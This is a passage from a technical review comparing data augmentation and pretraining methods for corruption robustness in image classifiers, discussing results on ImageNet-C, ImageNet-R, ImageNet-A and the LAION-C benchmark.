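Modas and colleagues compared the methods on the full ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They took the networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and both together from RobustBench. The mCE scores for these networks exactly match those in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

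| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 38.1% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 52.6% | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 55.0% | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.1% | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5% | 59.9% | 51.3 |

PRIME is probably the most serious rival to PixMix here, because neither network used the consistency loss. Its mCE is 8.3 points lower than PixMix's, or 6.8 after adjusting for the different ordinary networks, and its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points lower. It needs no stored pictures, and on the smaller ImageNet subset it took 1.27 times as long to train as an ordinary network, compared with 1.20 for AugMix. The main reservation is that, by the distance measurement above, PRIME's pictures come much closer to the ImageNet-C corruptions than AugMix's do, so its lead may be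 smaller on other kinds of corruption.

PRIME can also generate its images before training, as DeepAugment does. On the 100-class subset, one stored PRIME copy of each photograph gave about 65% accuracy on corrupted images, above AugMix's 60.7%. Four copies gave 67.2%, and new copies in every epoch gave 68.8%. Adding the consistency loss raised accuracy to 71.6%.

Replacing a trained network's stored batch normalization statistics with those of unlabelled corrupted pictures can improve its accuracy without further training. Using 400 such pictures raised the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on the same subset from 49.7% to 63.9%, which is higher than AugMix's accuracy without this correction. AugMix reached 73.0% with the correction. The method presumably works best when the incoming pictures share one kind of corruption, such as those from a camera in steady fog.

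### NoisyMix and other combinations

The noisy Mixup that NoisyMix adds to AugMix blends pairs of photographs, either as pictures or as signals inside the network, and adds random noise to the result. On ImageNet, Erichson and colleagues report these scores for a ResNet-50:

| Measure | AugMix | NoisyMix |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 48.3% | 52.3% |
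| Accuracy on ImageNet-C without noise | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-R | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| Flip rate on ImageNet-P (lower is better) | 37.6 | 28.5 |

About half of NoisyMix's lead on ImageNet-C disappears when the noise corruptions are excluded, as expected for a method that trains on noise. Its accuracy of 52.3% is close to that of DeepAugment alone and almost six points below that of DeepAugment with AugMix. It does better on renditions, where its error of 54.3% is about a point above the combination's 53.2%. Its flip rate is the lowest in the study and is still lower without noise (29.7 against 37.2).

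NoisyMix is a better match for PixMix on small images and leads the RobustBench ranking there. Its ResNet-18 has a 29.0% error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, while Huang and colleagues measured 31.4% for PixMix with the same architecture. The comparison is loose because the training settings differ and only NoisyMix trains on noise.

The PixMix paper tests PixMix with CutMix but not with DeepAugment. Running PixMix on DeepAugment's stored images would be simple, but it would probably help less than AugMix does. PixMix and DeepAugment both help most on noise, and PixMix helps little on blur, where AugMix adds the most to DeepAugment. A test of the combination should therefore report blur scores separately and compare the results with DeepAugment and AugMix on the same network.

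### More data helps with different images

Pretraining, which means training first on a larger collection of pictures, can match augmentation on corrupted images. It also helps with images that augmentation barely helps with, such as those in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 tends to mislabel them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two methods on a ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network with 88 million parameters. The pretraining used about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels.

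| Training of the ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error | ImageNet-A, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.7 | 57.5% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 47.9% | 11.5% |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 24.2% | 45.4% |

The network trained with augmentation was better on artificial corruptions, although the pretrained network had seen roughly 1,000 times as many labelled pictures. The pretrained network was far better on renditions and difficult photographs. Part of its lead on renditions probably comes from its Instagram training data, since people post drawings and paintings there.

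Both the amount and the kind of training data affect robustness. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled photographs as ImageNet, scored an mCE of 65.8, the same as PixMix. Its error on renditions was 62.8%, barely below the 63.9% from ordinary training.

Augmentation also has limits on photographs of ordinary scenes. In a test with 20 types of shopfront, networks trained on North American pictures made about twice as many errors on French shops as on North American ones. DeepAugment raised the error rate from 27.2% to 30.5% on North American shops and from 56.7% to 59.1% on French ones, while AugMix lowered it slightly, to 26.6% and 55.4%. French buildings and shop designs look visibly different, and distorting textures does not teach a network those differences.

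### What remains to be gained with large pretrained models

Large models have since overtaken even the best of these combinations on ImageNet-C. DINOv3 scores 19.6, compared with 53.6 for the ResNet-50 and 44.5 for the ResNeXt-101, both trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Augmentation can still help transformers, since in the MoireMix experiments PixMix and its variants raised the accuracy of a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet by 14 to 20 points on corrupted images. The size and variety of the pretraining data are therefore more likely than the type of network to reduce the benefit of augmentation.

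There is little evidence on adding these augmentations to a pretrained model. Fine-tuning DINOv2 with S²-FracMix raised accuracy by less than 0.4 points, but that experiment measured clean accuracy on birds and cars, not robustness. Robustness could still improve, since the CLIP and DINOv2 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 lost accuracy under common alterations.

ImageNet-C may not measure such an improvement properly. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that its corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on huge collections of web images. Searching the LAION collection, they easily found photographs with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage. They also measured each test set's distance from LAION in the features of a CLIP network, which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for their own test set, LAION-C. A high ImageNet-C score from such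 a model may therefore reflect training on many blurry pictures rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar distortions.

This distinction matters little to a developer whose camera produces blur, because the model handles blur well either way, but it matters for predicting how a model will perform under a fault nobody anticipated. It also limits what we can conclude from the ImageNet-C scores of AugMix, PixMix and DeepAugment. These scores are a fair test of networks trained on ImageNet alone, but a gain of 12 or 23 points does not predict the gain for a model already trained on billions of web images.

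LAION-C uses six deliberately artificial distortions at five intensities. It groups ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, to make comparison with people practical. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The models' scores had levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. The best models matched the best human observers on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. People had been well ahead of models in the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

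They then fine-tuned one large vision transformer, which had already trained on two billion LAION images, on about 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | covers it with patches from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
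| Vertical lines | rebuilds it from bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | overlays squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | shifts strips and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Training on altered images can therefore still greatly improve a large pretrained model. But Li and colleagues trained on the test distortions themselves in this experiment, and did so only to show that the task is solvable. Networks have long been able to learn a specific distortion this way without getting better at handling others.

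A useful experiment would fine-tune the same pretrained model with ordinary training, AugMix, PixMix, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix, and test all four versions on LAION-C. The results for each distortion would matter as much as the average. PixMix lays pictures over photographs, so it might do well on geometric shapes for the same reason it does well on the wave patterns in ImageNet-C-bar. A gain on glitched images or vertical lines, which look less like the images these methods produce, would be better evidence that the methods still add robustness to unfamiliar distortions.
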